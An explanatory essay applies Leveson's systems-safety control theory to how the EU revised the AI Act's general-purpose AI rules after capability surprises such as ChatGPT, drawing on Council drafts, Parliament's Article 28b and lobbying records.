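# How AI capability surprises changed government policy, from ChatGPT to DeepSeek-R1

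## How regulators' beliefs about AI go out of date

A *capability surprise* is a public AI release whose abilities, cost, reach or origin contradict an assumption written into policy. Between November 2022 and January 2025, the American company OpenAI made two such releases and the Chinese company DeepSeek made one. During that period and the months after it, officials in the European Union, the United States and China revised laws, orders, export controls and guidelines on AI.

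| Date | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | A free chat page that let anyone with a browser use a capable language model |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | A large jump over ChatGPT's first model on professional exams, by OpenAI's own tests |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | A Chinese reasoning model, free to download, which DeepSeek reported to be on a par with OpenAI's o1 |

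ChatGPT was new mostly in how many people it reached. OpenAI released it as a free "research preview", built on a model in the GPT-3.5 series that, according to the launch announcement, had finished training in early 2022. Selected programmers had had access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020. Within a week of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported a million users, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Much of ChatGPT's ability was therefore at least months old when most people, including officials, first tried it.

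### The technical terms

A *language model* is a program that computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It produces sentences, answers or computer code by repeating that step. The developer gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*, until the model's predictions fit a huge body of text. Usually, people then rate the model's answers, and the developer trains it further towards the ones they prefer. ChatGPT is a chat product that runs on such a model.

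A *foundation model* is trained on broad data and can be adapted by others to many tasks, from legal search to customer service. This makes it hard to regulate by intended use, because it has no single intended use. Developers don't program in its skills one by one, so they discover much of what it can do by testing it after training, and users later find more.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of word pieces in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion word pieces, so the estimate is roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Officials can ask for this number before a model is released, which helps explain why they came to use it in rules.

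DeepSeek-R1 was a *reasoning model* released with *open weights*. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to a good result. Releasing open weights means publishing the model's trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

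### How a controller acts on its beliefs

Safety engineers have studied for decades what happens when a person or machine controls a system based on an inaccurate belief about it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a theory of accidents around this problem, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), she treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when nothing adequately constrains component failures, outside disturbances or bad interactions between parts.

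A controller, for her, can be a piece of software, a pilot or a company's management, and it needs four things:

- a goal, such as a temperature to maintain, or in STAMP a safety constraint to enforce;
- a means of action, so that it can affect the state of the process;
- observability, meaning some way to find out what state the process is in;
- a model of the process.

A *control action* is something a controller does to constrain the process. In AI policy, that means a law, an order, a licence requirement or a guideline. *Feedback* is information about the process that reaches the controller and can correct the controller's model of it.

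The *process model* is the controller's set of beliefs about the thing it controls. Leveson says it includes the relationships that should hold among the variables, the current state, and the ways the process can change state. An air traffic control system needs a much larger model than a thermostat, which needs only the setpoint, the current temperature, and perhaps a rule or two about how heating changes the temperature.

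In AI policy, the first kind of content might be that certain uses of AI require checks before sale. The second covers who can build a capable system and what such systems can do now. The third covers change: how fast abilities grow, what the next advance will cost, and how long a rival needs to catch up. Policymakers can easily leave this third kind unwritten. US chip export controls came to depend on a belief of this kind, the *lead assumption*, which holds that denying China advanced chips keeps American AI ahead by a large and predictable margin.

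When the process model doesn't match the process, Leveson expects one of four kinds of inadequate control action. The table illustrates her list with a thermostat and a government.

| Inadequate control action | Thermostat that registers a cold room as warm | Government with a mistaken picture of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong or unsafe command | Switches on the cooling | Imposes a duty that suits an older kind of system and misfires on the new one |
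| A needed command is missing | Leaves the heating off | Puts no duty on a kind of system its drafters did not expect |
| A sound command at the wrong time | Starts heating after the pipes have frozen | Brings in a sensible duty after the systems are in wide use |
| Control that stops too soon or lasts too long | Cuts the heating before the room is warm | Drops a control early, or keeps one whose reason has gone |

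One of her physical examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that needed its descent engines until it touched the surface. The software was supposed to shut the engines off as soon as sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown, but the legs also produced false signals when they unfolded. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in their handbook on STPA, the hazard analysis method that goes with STAMP, that this noise was expected but missing from the software requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up.

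No part broke. The sensors were very sensitive by design, and the software followed its requirements. The shutdown could be classed as a wrong command or as control that stopped too soon, so the four kinds overlap slightly. What matters for policy is that a controller can follow its procedure faithfully and still cause the loss, because the procedure relies on a false picture of the system.

Bad control actions can also have causes other than a bad process model. Leveson lists poor decision procedures, sound commands that nobody carries out, and several controllers giving conflicting commands to the same process. A weak AI rule therefore doesn't prove that the people who wrote it misunderstood AI. They may have understood it well but had other goals or been overruled.

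### The regulator as a controller

Leveson applies the same scheme to whole industries. Her diagram of a regulated American industry has the legislature at the top, then regulatory agencies on a level with industry associations, unions, insurers and courts. Below them are company management, project and operations managers, and finally the physical process. Each level constrains the one beneath it through legislation, regulations, standards, certification and penalties. Information goes back up to legislatures through government reports, lobbying, hearings and news of accidents, and to agencies through certification information, reports of changes, incident reports and whistleblowers.

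Every level needs a process model, but the models differ in how detailed they are. In Leveson's example of an oil company, the manager of a refinery has to know the condition of its safety equipment and the training of its workers, while the chief executive knows far less about any one refinery and needs a broader view of safety across all of them. Legislators are even further removed from daily operations. They don't need to know the details of how a language model computes the next word, but they do have to be roughly right about a few large matters, such as who can build a powerful model, what people use it for and what it costs.

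A basic principle of systems theory, in Leveson's words, is that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". In November 2022, governments had few channels for getting information from AI developers. Neither EU nor US law required developers to tell a government about a new general-purpose language model before releasing it. Aviation regulators receive change reports and certification information, but governments received nothing similar for AI, so they relied on public launches for much of their feedback.

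A case from public health shows how much officials depend on the channel through which information reaches them. In May 2000 heavy rain washed bacteria from manure into a well that supplied the town of Walkerton, Ontario. On 17 May a laboratory told the manager of the town's water utility that samples from two days earlier contained *E. coli*. When health officials asked him about the water, he said it was fine and did not disclose the results. The officials inferred the danger from other evidence. A pediatrician phoned with a suspicion on 19 May, a patient tested positive the next day, and on 21 May the health unit told residents to boil their water without waiting for its own samples. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill.

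The health unit had the authority to act and used it once it suspected the water. For days, however, the organisation it was trying to check on held the only measurement that could have settled the question. AI regulators are in a similar position when a developer holds the test results for its own models, even where nobody hides anything. The Walkerton officials also had to choose between quick feedback and reliable feedback. Leveson notes the same trade-off in water testing generally, where measuring leftover chlorine gives a fast hint of contamination, while analysing samples takes longer but is more accurate. When millions of people try a new model within weeks of its launch, regulators quickly learn a lot about its reach but not much about, for instance, how it performs in a hospital.

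### Time lags and asynchronous evolution

Even good information takes time to travel around the control loop. Leveson distinguishes three delays, each with a rough counterpart in government. *Dead time* is the delay before the mechanism that carries out a command responds, as when a legislature passes an act whose duties apply only years later. *Time constants* describe how slowly the process itself responds, as when firms need months to change a product. *Feedback delay* arises when sensors take readings only at intervals. For example, OpenAI finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022, but the public did not see the result until the end of November.

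Leveson writes that developing or changing a standard can take years, so standards may lag behind current technology and practice. By her figures, technologies in the industries she was writing about reached the market in two to three years and might be obsolete in five, whereas GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT.

A delay does the most harm when another part of the system moves quickly. Merck, a drug company, marketed the painkiller Vioxx heavily, and sales paid for more marketing, which brought more sales. Reports of side effects should have slowed this growth, but doctors had written millions of prescriptions by the time the first severe ones appeared, too late to hold back sales. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. People can likewise adopt a popular AI product within weeks, while evidence of harm takes months or years to emerge, if anybody is collecting it.

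A common response to delay is to hand responsibility down to people who get information sooner. Leveson writes that in periods of rapid technical change, lower levels may have to add to or modify the controls passed down to them. For AI, that would mean giving developers much of the responsibility. But she adds that the level above still needs feedback on whether the arrangement works. According to the accident reports, a badly managed move from direct oversight to looser supervision contributed to the loss of the Mars Polar Lander and two other spacecraft.

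Leveson takes a second idea, *asynchronous evolution*, from the ergonomist Jacques Leplat. It occurs when one part of a system changes and related parts do not. The Ariane 5 rocket, for example, flew a different trajectory from the Ariane 4, but its engineers kept the Ariane 4's software for the inertial reference system. The new trajectory violated an assumption in that software, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch.

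Her pacemaker example may be closer to the problem with general-purpose AI. The designers of pacemakers assumed adult patients who would lie quietly while a doctor programmed the device. Later, doctors began to implant them in children. The assumptions behind the hazard analysis failed because the users had changed, regardless of the hardware. A law's list of AI uses can go out of date in the same way when people start using a language model for something new, even if the developer hasn't changed the model.

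### Wrong, incomplete and stale

So far "mismatch" has covered several different problems that need different fixes. A process model can be wrong from the start. It can be incomplete, leaving out some states the process may enter, which Leveson considers the most common form of mismatch. Or it can be *stale*, meaning it was adequate when the controller formed it but no longer matches the process. An explosion at a Dutch chemical plant in 2014 offers examples of all three.

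*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, April 2026) describes the accident at Shell's plant in Moerdijk. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short maintenance stop. They warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid hydrocarbon, which reacted with the catalyst pellets inside. Gas formed, and an automatic device that kept liquid out of the flare also trapped the gas. The operators thought the reactor was starting up too slowly and added heat. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded.

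Both the designers and the operators believed that the nitrogen flow was not critical, so the work instructions left it out. Nothing in Leveson's account suggests that this was ever true, so the belief seems to have been wrong from the start. Engineers had configured the automated control system for normal running, and it gave little or no help during a restart, when the operators most needed it.

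The outdated belief was about the catalyst, which tests had once shown did not react with ethylbenzene. Its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests, so people at the plant went on believing that a runaway reaction was impossible. Leveson and Thomas describe what looks like the same case without naming the plant, and date the original finding to the 1970s. The two accounts disagree about the warnings. The handbook describes two earlier explosions at the company's other plants, while the 2026 article describes similar incidents in which special conditions prevented an explosion. In both accounts, the company had received feedback that contradicted the belief, but its designers did not change their minds.

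The Dutch regulators who oversaw the plant left companies to identify their own shortcomings, partly because they lacked resources. At annual inspections, they checked that the right procedures existed on paper and made a few spot checks of whether people followed them. That routine seems unlikely to have alerted them to a changed catalyst.

Wrong, incomplete and outdated beliefs about AI need different remedies. Officials who held a wrong belief needed better expertise when they drafted the rule. If their understanding was incomplete, the rule needs a wider scope, and perhaps a default duty on systems that the drafters cannot foresee. If their beliefs have gone out of date, somebody needs to keep checking them, and there needs to be a quick way to amend the rule. Surprise alone doesn't show that a government's beliefs went out of date. They must also have been adequate once, which can be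 difficult to show. GPT-3 was public knowledge from 2020, so a 2021 rule that had no place for general-purpose language models may have been incomplete when it was published.

It is much easier to tell when a rule is out of date if its assumptions were written down. Leveson and Thomas give an example from TCAS, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. It was required to handle up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. Beside that requirement, the specification explained that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and that this would be the maximum for the next 20 years. Anyone reading the document later can compare the forecast with actual traffic. Many calculations in TCAS depend on that density, so a change in traffic would be a reason to recheck them.

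The handbook turns this into a routine. For each critical assumption, engineers should record what it is, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it turns out to be false. They have to plan that response before any bad news arrives, since people under pressure tend to explain away unwelcome signals. They can also name future events, called *signposts*, that trigger a check. Few laws come with such a record. Readers usually have to infer the assumptions behind an AI rule from its definitions, its thresholds and what officials said at the time, and they may infer wrongly.

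### Five questions for each case

Researchers have begun to apply Leveson's methods to AI, mostly to study developers and operators and less often to study governments as rule-makers. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, model a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally, and they set the system's boundary at the company. They found no person or body named in the public record as responsible for several important control actions, including the authority to pause or restrict a deployment, though they add that such owners may well exist inside companies. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, write for people who design, deploy and operate systems that contain AI. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that monitors chats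 with AI agents, so a government appears there as a user of AI.

With a government as the controller and AI development as the process, the scheme comes down to five questions about each revision of policy:

1. What did the old rule assume about AI?
2. What signal contradicted the assumption?
3. By what route did the signal reach the officials who could change the rule?
4. What control action did they change?
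5. What did the new rule still get wrong?

Hindsight can distort the answer to the first question. Leveson finds most of what the operators at Moerdijk did understandable given what they knew, although their decision to add heat looks reckless to anyone who knows that the reactor blew up. Nobody had trained them for a restart, they expected alarms and pressure swings, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Officials should likewise be judged by the information they had, or could reasonably have got, on the day they wrote the rule.

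The second and third questions are separate because the same news can reach government by different routes. A minister may try a chatbot at home, read a newspaper, hear from a company's lobbyist or receive a report from a government laboratory. Lobbying is one of the upward channels in Leveson's diagram, and it carries information selected by people with a stake in the answer. News that came mainly through lobbying may have corrected one belief and distorted another.

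The aftermath of Vioxx gives a reason to expect that a revision will leave something wrong. In 2007 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator, new powers and duties by law. Matthieu Couturier, a student of Leveson's, modelled the likely effects. Leveson reports that he found most of the changes useful and a few possibly counterproductive. His larger complaint was that the reform dealt only with the regulator and left in place the pressures on physicians and drug companies, which could erode the improvements. A revision prompted by one AI release runs a similar risk, because it tends to correct the belief that the release disproved and leave related beliefs unexamined.

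## The EU proposal of 2021 and its repair before ChatGPT

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a regulation called the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states meet, then had to agree on its text. Before negotiating with Parliament, the Council settles its own position, called a *general approach*. National officials prepare it under a presidency that rotates among member states every six months. Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic held the presidency in turn from July 2021 to December 2022, and each rewrote the rules for AI systems with no single purpose. They had finished these revisions by the time ChatGPT came out.

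### How the proposal sorted AI

The Commission classified AI risk by how people use the technology. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe four classes of use: the Act bans the riskiest, puts extensive duties on high-risk uses, requires some transparency for limited-risk ones and leaves the rest alone. Many of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and places it on the EU market under its own name.

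A system's class depends largely on its *intended purpose*. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which became the general approach, defines this as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026), Risto Uuk illustrates the design with a spam filter and a tool that screens job applicants. Uuk heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

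Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. Its manual describes that use, and recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III. The seller must therefore meet the high-risk requirements before putting the software on the market. In the Council's wording, the seller has to look for risks "in view of the intended purpose", choose training data that suit the setting where employers will use the tool, and test the tool against measures appropriate to its purpose. A spam filter is not on the list, so its seller has almost no obligations under the Act.

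Suppose a third company trains a text model and sells access to it. One customer uses it to rank job applications and another uses it to sort junk mail. Both customers use the same weights, and the developer's manual mentions neither use. The developer can't assess risks in view of an intended purpose, because it hasn't stated one.

The proposal fits this model poorly whether the model is classed as low-risk or high-risk. If it is classed as low-risk because nobody sells it for hiring, a customer who builds a hiring tool on it bears all the duties, including those about training data the customer has never seen. Classing it as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring requires the developer to prepare for every use on the list, in settings the developer knows nothing about.

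The proposal therefore assumed that a developer builds and sells a system for a known job. In that case, the company that specifies the use also controls the data and the design, so a regulator can deal with one firm.

This was a reasonable description of much of the older AI. Gstrein and colleagues explain that developers using traditional machine learning needed a new labelled dataset and a new model for each task. A model could be so specialised that it detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but noticeably worse in similar scans from another. Foundation models such as GPT-3 were much less tied to a single task.

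The Commission planned for some kinds of change by proposing that it could add uses to Annex III through *delegated acts*, which amend parts of a law without reopening the whole. In the Council's version, a new use had to fall within one of the eight areas already listed. The Commission could respond if employers found a new and risky way to use AI on their staff. But it could not use this power to cover a system that had no particular use, because it could only add uses to the list.

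### Early warnings and the Slovenian exemption

According to Uuk, his institute and other stakeholders warned during the public consultation in August 2021 that the draft did not address general-purpose AI, which spanned the high-risk categories. Uuk was describing his own side's lobbying five years later, but the Council's documents show that governments were working on the problem within months of August 2021.

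In a progress report of 22 November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the Slovenian presidency of the Council of the EU announced a new section on general-purpose AI. The presidency had drawn on discussions among national officials and written comments from 18 member states. It explained that another company might build general-purpose technology into its own system, leaving the original developer with little or no influence over whether that system complied with the law.

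The Slovenian presidency proposed making operators responsible if they specified an intended purpose for a general-purpose AI (GPAI) system and put it on the market for that purpose. Such an operator would count as the provider. The text followed a week later, on 29 November. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying explanation, which describes systems able to perform functions such as speech recognition, question answering and translation. The presidency wrote that such systems have no intended purpose within the meaning of the regulation, so placing one on the market "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements or obligations".

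That exempted the developer of the text model in the example above, whether it sold access to the model or released it as open source. Only the firm that turned the model into a hiring tool would have to meet the high-risk duties.

Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* summarised the change as excluding all general-purpose systems from the Act's scope. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, one commenter thought the change weakened the Act because companies could avoid assessments for the systems that most needed them. The commenter also saw an advantage in giving general-purpose systems their own legal category, because lawmakers could later impose duties on them without burdening other low-risk AI.

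The presidency correctly saw that these systems have no intended purpose, and it concluded that the law should not regulate their developers. The next presidency started from much the same facts and concluded the opposite. A better process model can improve a rule, but officials still have to decide who should bear the burden.

### The French and Czech texts

On 13 May 2022 the French presidency circulated a text that replaced the Slovenian article with three new ones, Articles 4a to 4c. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that these covered general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their developers some of the proposal's obligations. Developers would also have to cooperate with companies that built final products on their systems. National officials discussed the text on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's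 *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, which notes that the new definition included open-source software.

The French presidency also changed how the text identified a general-purpose system. The Slovenian explanation had referred to systems "able to perform" general functions, while the French one referred to systems that the provider *intended* to perform such functions. This let the drafters keep the Act's approach of starting from the provider's intentions, by treating generality as the intention. The French wording suits an advertised translation or speech service better than a large language model, whose developer discovers many of its abilities only after training.

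The Czech presidency took over in July 2022 and held a debate on policy options. By late September, it had written a draft that left the details of the new duties for the Commission to set later in *implementing acts*. These are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers granted by a law. In this case, a committee of member-state representatives would vote on the rules before the Commission adopted them.

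On 27 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, the software trade association BSA published the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act and High-Risk Obligations*. The statement dealt specifically with high-risk duties for general-purpose AI and endorsed the Commission's aim of keeping rules to the minimum necessary.

The last changes to the general-purpose provisions were small. The Czech presidency's draft of 19 October, published as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), told the Commission to consider how companies along the supply chain depend on one another when it wrote the implementing acts. The draft also added fines, left out of the September version by mistake, for providers of general-purpose systems that broke the rules. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the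 AI Act* is therefore nearly right to describe the provisions as unchanged from late September.

Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported on 15 November that the presidency had sent out its final text the previous Friday. On 18 November the member states' permanent representatives in Brussels agreed unanimously to submit it to ministers "without any changes". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the text as the general approach on 6 December, so the vote looks more like a response to ChatGPT than it was.

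### What the Council required and what it postponed

The Council defined a general-purpose AI system as one that the provider intends "to perform generally applicable functions". Its examples were image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation. Under Article 4a, such systems had to meet only the special rules in Article 4b and a few other provisions, such as the Act's bans and transparency duties. The same rules applied whether or not the developer sold the system as a pre-trained model, and whether or not the customer trained it further.

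Article 4b covered general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as parts of them. Because these systems lacked an intended purpose, the Council specified that, for them, references to intended purpose in the high-risk rules meant *possible use* as a high-risk system. The developer of the text model could no longer avoid those rules by saying that it had never meant the model for hiring.

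Most of the duties, however, would begin only when the Commission's implementing acts applied.

| Duty for the developer | When it would begin |
|---|---|
| Meet the high-risk requirements, in a form adapted to general-purpose systems | When the implementing acts apply |
| Assess its own system for compliance, monitor it after sale and fulfil several other provider duties | When the implementing acts apply |
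| Keep technical documentation available to authorities for ten years | Not tied to the implementing acts |
| Cooperate with companies that build high-risk systems on its own, and give them the information they need | Not tied to the implementing acts, though the Commission could specify the details later |

The third duty may have meant little at first, because the duty to draw up that documentation was one of the high-risk requirements. The fourth was probably the most substantial of the duties that were not delayed. It addressed part of the problem in the hiring example, where the customer is responsible for a model someone else trained.

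The Commission would have had up to 18 months after the Act entered into force to adopt the implementing acts that set the high-risk requirements. It was to "specify and adapt" those requirements based on the systems' characteristics, technical feasibility, the supply chain, and market and technological developments. The Council decided in 2022 that developers should have duties, but left most of their content for later. The final Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so the same clause would have given the Commission until about February 2026.

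The Council of the EU had reasons to wait. In the cover note to its text, it explained that the implementing acts would follow a consultation and a detailed impact assessment, and that member states would keep the final say. Rules written later could also draw on better knowledge of the technology. Accepting a delay to gain that knowledge is sensible when a technology changes slowly, but it was risky for a product that could spread as fast as ChatGPT did.

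Article 4c exempted a developer from all the Article 4b duties if its instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. The developer had to make the exclusion in good faith, and it didn't count if the developer had sufficient reasons to think that people might misuse the system. A developer that learned of misuse had to take proportionate measures to stop it. A company with a public chat page would have struggled to claim that it expected nobody to use it to assess job applications. Still, the developer made the first judgement, and a regulator would have had to show that the developer had sufficient reasons to expect misuse.

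Industry groups disliked both the duties and the postponement. Before the vote, BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI went against the logic of the risk-based approach and noted that the Commission's draft had not included such systems. On 2 December, Allied for Startups complained in *AI Act & startups* (2022) that the Czech text defined general-purpose AI very broadly and applied most of the Act's requirements to it.

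Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argued in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) that lawmakers should not leave such a central question to the Commission. It wanted the impact assessment written into Article 4b, which did not mention one. It also proposed that developers lose their exemption only if they promoted their systems for high-risk uses. Under the Council's wording, a developer could lose the exemption by having reason to expect misuse.

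BusinessEurope treated the omission in the 2021 proposal as part of the design, while Uuk calls it a hole. Both readings are possible. The Commission deliberately chose to regulate applications, and a drafter who understood GPT-3 well might still have preferred to put every duty on the company that decides how a model is used. If so, the omission reflected a policy choice that other governments came to reject, rather than the drafters' ignorance of AI. But it looks more like a case the drafters hadn't thought through, because the proposal did not explain how that company could meet duties about a model it hadn't built, and the Slovenian presidency had to add an article to say who the provider was.

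If it was a mistake, the process model was incomplete from the start, because models of this kind were already on sale in April 2021. The Slovenian presidency wrote its article seven months later, and no capability surprise occurred in between.

### Were legislators caught unprepared?

In a July 2026 article, Uuk responded to critics who say that ChatGPT caught the negotiators by surprise and proved that regulators are always one product cycle behind. He argues that people had found the gap long before ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". He sees the Act as having adapted successfully, from the first Council drafts to the final law's rules for general-purpose models.

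He helped shape the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI, so he is defending a law he influenced. He describes the Slovenian move as suggesting that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, but does not mention that this treatment would have been an exemption. However, the documents support his point about timing even more strongly than he claims. He places the general approach around the time when ChatGPT was capturing the public imagination, but the member states had settled the wording before the public had seen ChatGPT.

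Gstrein and colleagues disagree, writing that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems "surprised" EU legislators in 2023. They consider Parliament's draft of June 2023 the first version of the Act to take full account of developments in general-purpose AI. One source they cite for the surprise is Kai Zenner, who ran the office of a member of Parliament, so some of their evidence comes from outside the institution that wrote the 2022 texts.

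The Council's text supports their claim about popularity. Its definition did not distinguish a speech recogniser from the most capable language model, and neither a system's abilities nor its number of users affected its developer's duties. Those duties still depended on the list of high-risk uses. Gstrein and colleagues mention large-scale phishing as one danger of general-purpose AI. A criminal can use a text model for phishing whether or not anyone uses it for a listed purpose such as hiring, so a risk assessment confined to the listed uses could easily miss that danger.

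The Council, at least, had therefore thought about general-purpose AI about a year before ChatGPT, and had corrected the belief that every AI system has an intended purpose. It had not considered how fast a single general-purpose product could spread, or whether the most capable models needed their own rules. Uuk's account gives the Council a little too much credit, because most of the new duties still had no content in December 2022.

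After the Council fixed its position, Parliament had the next chance to change the text. Its committees were due to vote in the first quarter of 2023, when ChatGPT was already widely known, and in June Parliament adopted separate duties for foundation models.

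## How the EU wrote rules for general-purpose models in 2023

The Council fixed its wording for the AI Act twelve days before ChatGPT came out. Parliament adopted its article on foundation models on 14 June 2023, and the *trilogue*, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text of an EU law, first met that evening. The negotiators themselves added a division of general-purpose models into two tiers. This history only partly supports the usual account, in which ChatGPT arrived while the EU's institutions were bargaining over the Act and the negotiators then wrote rules for it behind closed doors. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), for example, reported that the rise of ChatGPT had disrupted the talks.

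| Date | Text | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2022 | Council's general approach | Developers of general-purpose systems that might serve a listed high-risk use, with most duties postponed |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's Article 28b | Developers of all foundation models, whatever the use |
| 8 December 2023 | Trilogue agreement | Developers of all general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |

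### Text generators as a high-risk use

Brando Benifei, a social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a liberal, were the AI Act's *rapporteurs*, the members who steer a law through Parliament. They first tried to deal with ChatGPT by adding a line to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The version they circulated on 6 February 2023 classed AI-generated text as high-risk if people could mistake it for human writing, according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments to AI Act*, which relays Euractiv's reporting.

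*No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*, a newsletter post from the time, traces the idea to two amendments, one from each rapporteur and his colleagues. Both covered systems that produce complex text, such as news articles, novels or scientific papers, that would falsely appear to be a person's work. One exempted text that a human reviews and for which somebody established in the EU is legally responsible, while the other exempted obviously artistic work. Members seem to have tabled both in June 2022, during the committees' ordinary round of amendments, so the idea probably predates ChatGPT.

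Critics disagreed about what the new line would cover. Axel Voss, a conservative member, said it "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". He is quoted in *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels. According to the newsletter post, the line would miss ChatGPT entirely, because a person who types a question into a chatbot knows that a machine wrote the answer. Both complaints had some force because the rapporteurs were still sorting AI by its use, and "writing text" is too broad a category to help much in judging danger.

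On 9 March, one of the two lead negotiators said that provisions for systems like ChatGPT were still to come (Wallace, 2023, *AI Act's definition of 'high risk' is final obstacle to a deal*). By 26 April, the rapporteurs had deleted the line from Annex III, according to Table.Media. Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023) describes members who had given generative AI little attention in February and were racing to update the text by mid-April. This account is slightly too simple, since members had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, but they did move quickly. A full draft of the replacement is dated 14 April, about five weeks after the negotiator's remark.

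### Article 28b

The draft, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), attached the duties to the model itself. It kept the usual definition of a foundation model and added that the developer designs the model for generality of output. An accompanying recital (a paragraph explaining a law's reasons) noted that such models can perform tasks they weren't specifically trained for.

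Under the new Article 28b, a developer had to meet the requirements before releasing a model. It made no difference whether the developer sold access online, built the model into a product or released it as open source. In the version that Parliament adopted, developers had to:

- find and reduce the harm that the model could foreseeably do to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law, with the help of independent experts;
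- document the risks they could not remove;
- check their training data for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- meet sustainability standards;
- give companies that build on the model the documentation they need;
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models also had to disclose that a machine had produced the content, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Bird & Bird's *Committees to vote on Compromise Amendments* attributes the summary requirement to a last-minute amendment.

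This was a large change for the developer of the text model that one customer uses to rank job applications and another uses to sort junk mail. The developer would have had to look for dangers, such as phishing, that were outside the list of high-risk uses, and could no longer have avoided its duties by excluding high-risk uses in the model's manual.

The April draft went further in some respects. It required developers to collect each business customer's name, address and a copy of an identity document, to check a random sample of customers' actual uses, and to report serious incidents. It also required a new AI Office to keep a record of "large training runs", meaning the use of very large amounts of computing to produce powerful models. These provisions would have given regulators several sources of feedback they lacked in 2022. The customer checks seem to have been removed before the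 vote.

Two committees approved the text on 11 May. The full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and Table.Media reported no changes since the committee stage. Parliament had an advantage over the Council partly because it had been working more slowly, which gave it time to take in the new technology, as Kutterer (2024) points out in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. She also notes that Parliament put the foundation-model duties under the Act's title on high-risk uses, which made the text inconsistent because foundation models were not high-risk by default.

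Article 28b imposed much the same duties on a small company's first model as on GPT-4, a weakness that became important in the autumn. Few developers were close to meeting these duties. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a Stanford University study that found developers rarely disclosed enough about their data, computing and deployment to comply.

### What the companies asked for

Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings with outside groups about AI in 2023, up to 12 October, 225 of them before the June vote. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 185, or two-thirds, were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022, and about one in ten was with civil society. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when members were discussing duties for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, new to the list of leading lobbyists, had seven meetings in the year, four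 of them in March. Corporate Europe Observatory also counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials, 84 of them with industry.

The researchers got these figures by searching officials' own registers for words such as "artificial intelligence". The figures show who had access, but not whether a meeting changed anyone's mind. Lobbying may have led to the retreat from the high-risk label, as the group believes, but the label also had serious faults, and Parliament replaced it with duties that the same companies went on to fight.

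Members of the European Parliament also learned what ChatGPT could do in meetings with OpenAI, a company that the new duties would bind. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, recalled that OpenAI gave her a presentation of ChatGPT's capabilities, assured her that it did all it could to ensure safety, and asked for "flexibility". Corporate Europe Observatory calls such presentations a recurring feature of OpenAI's meetings.

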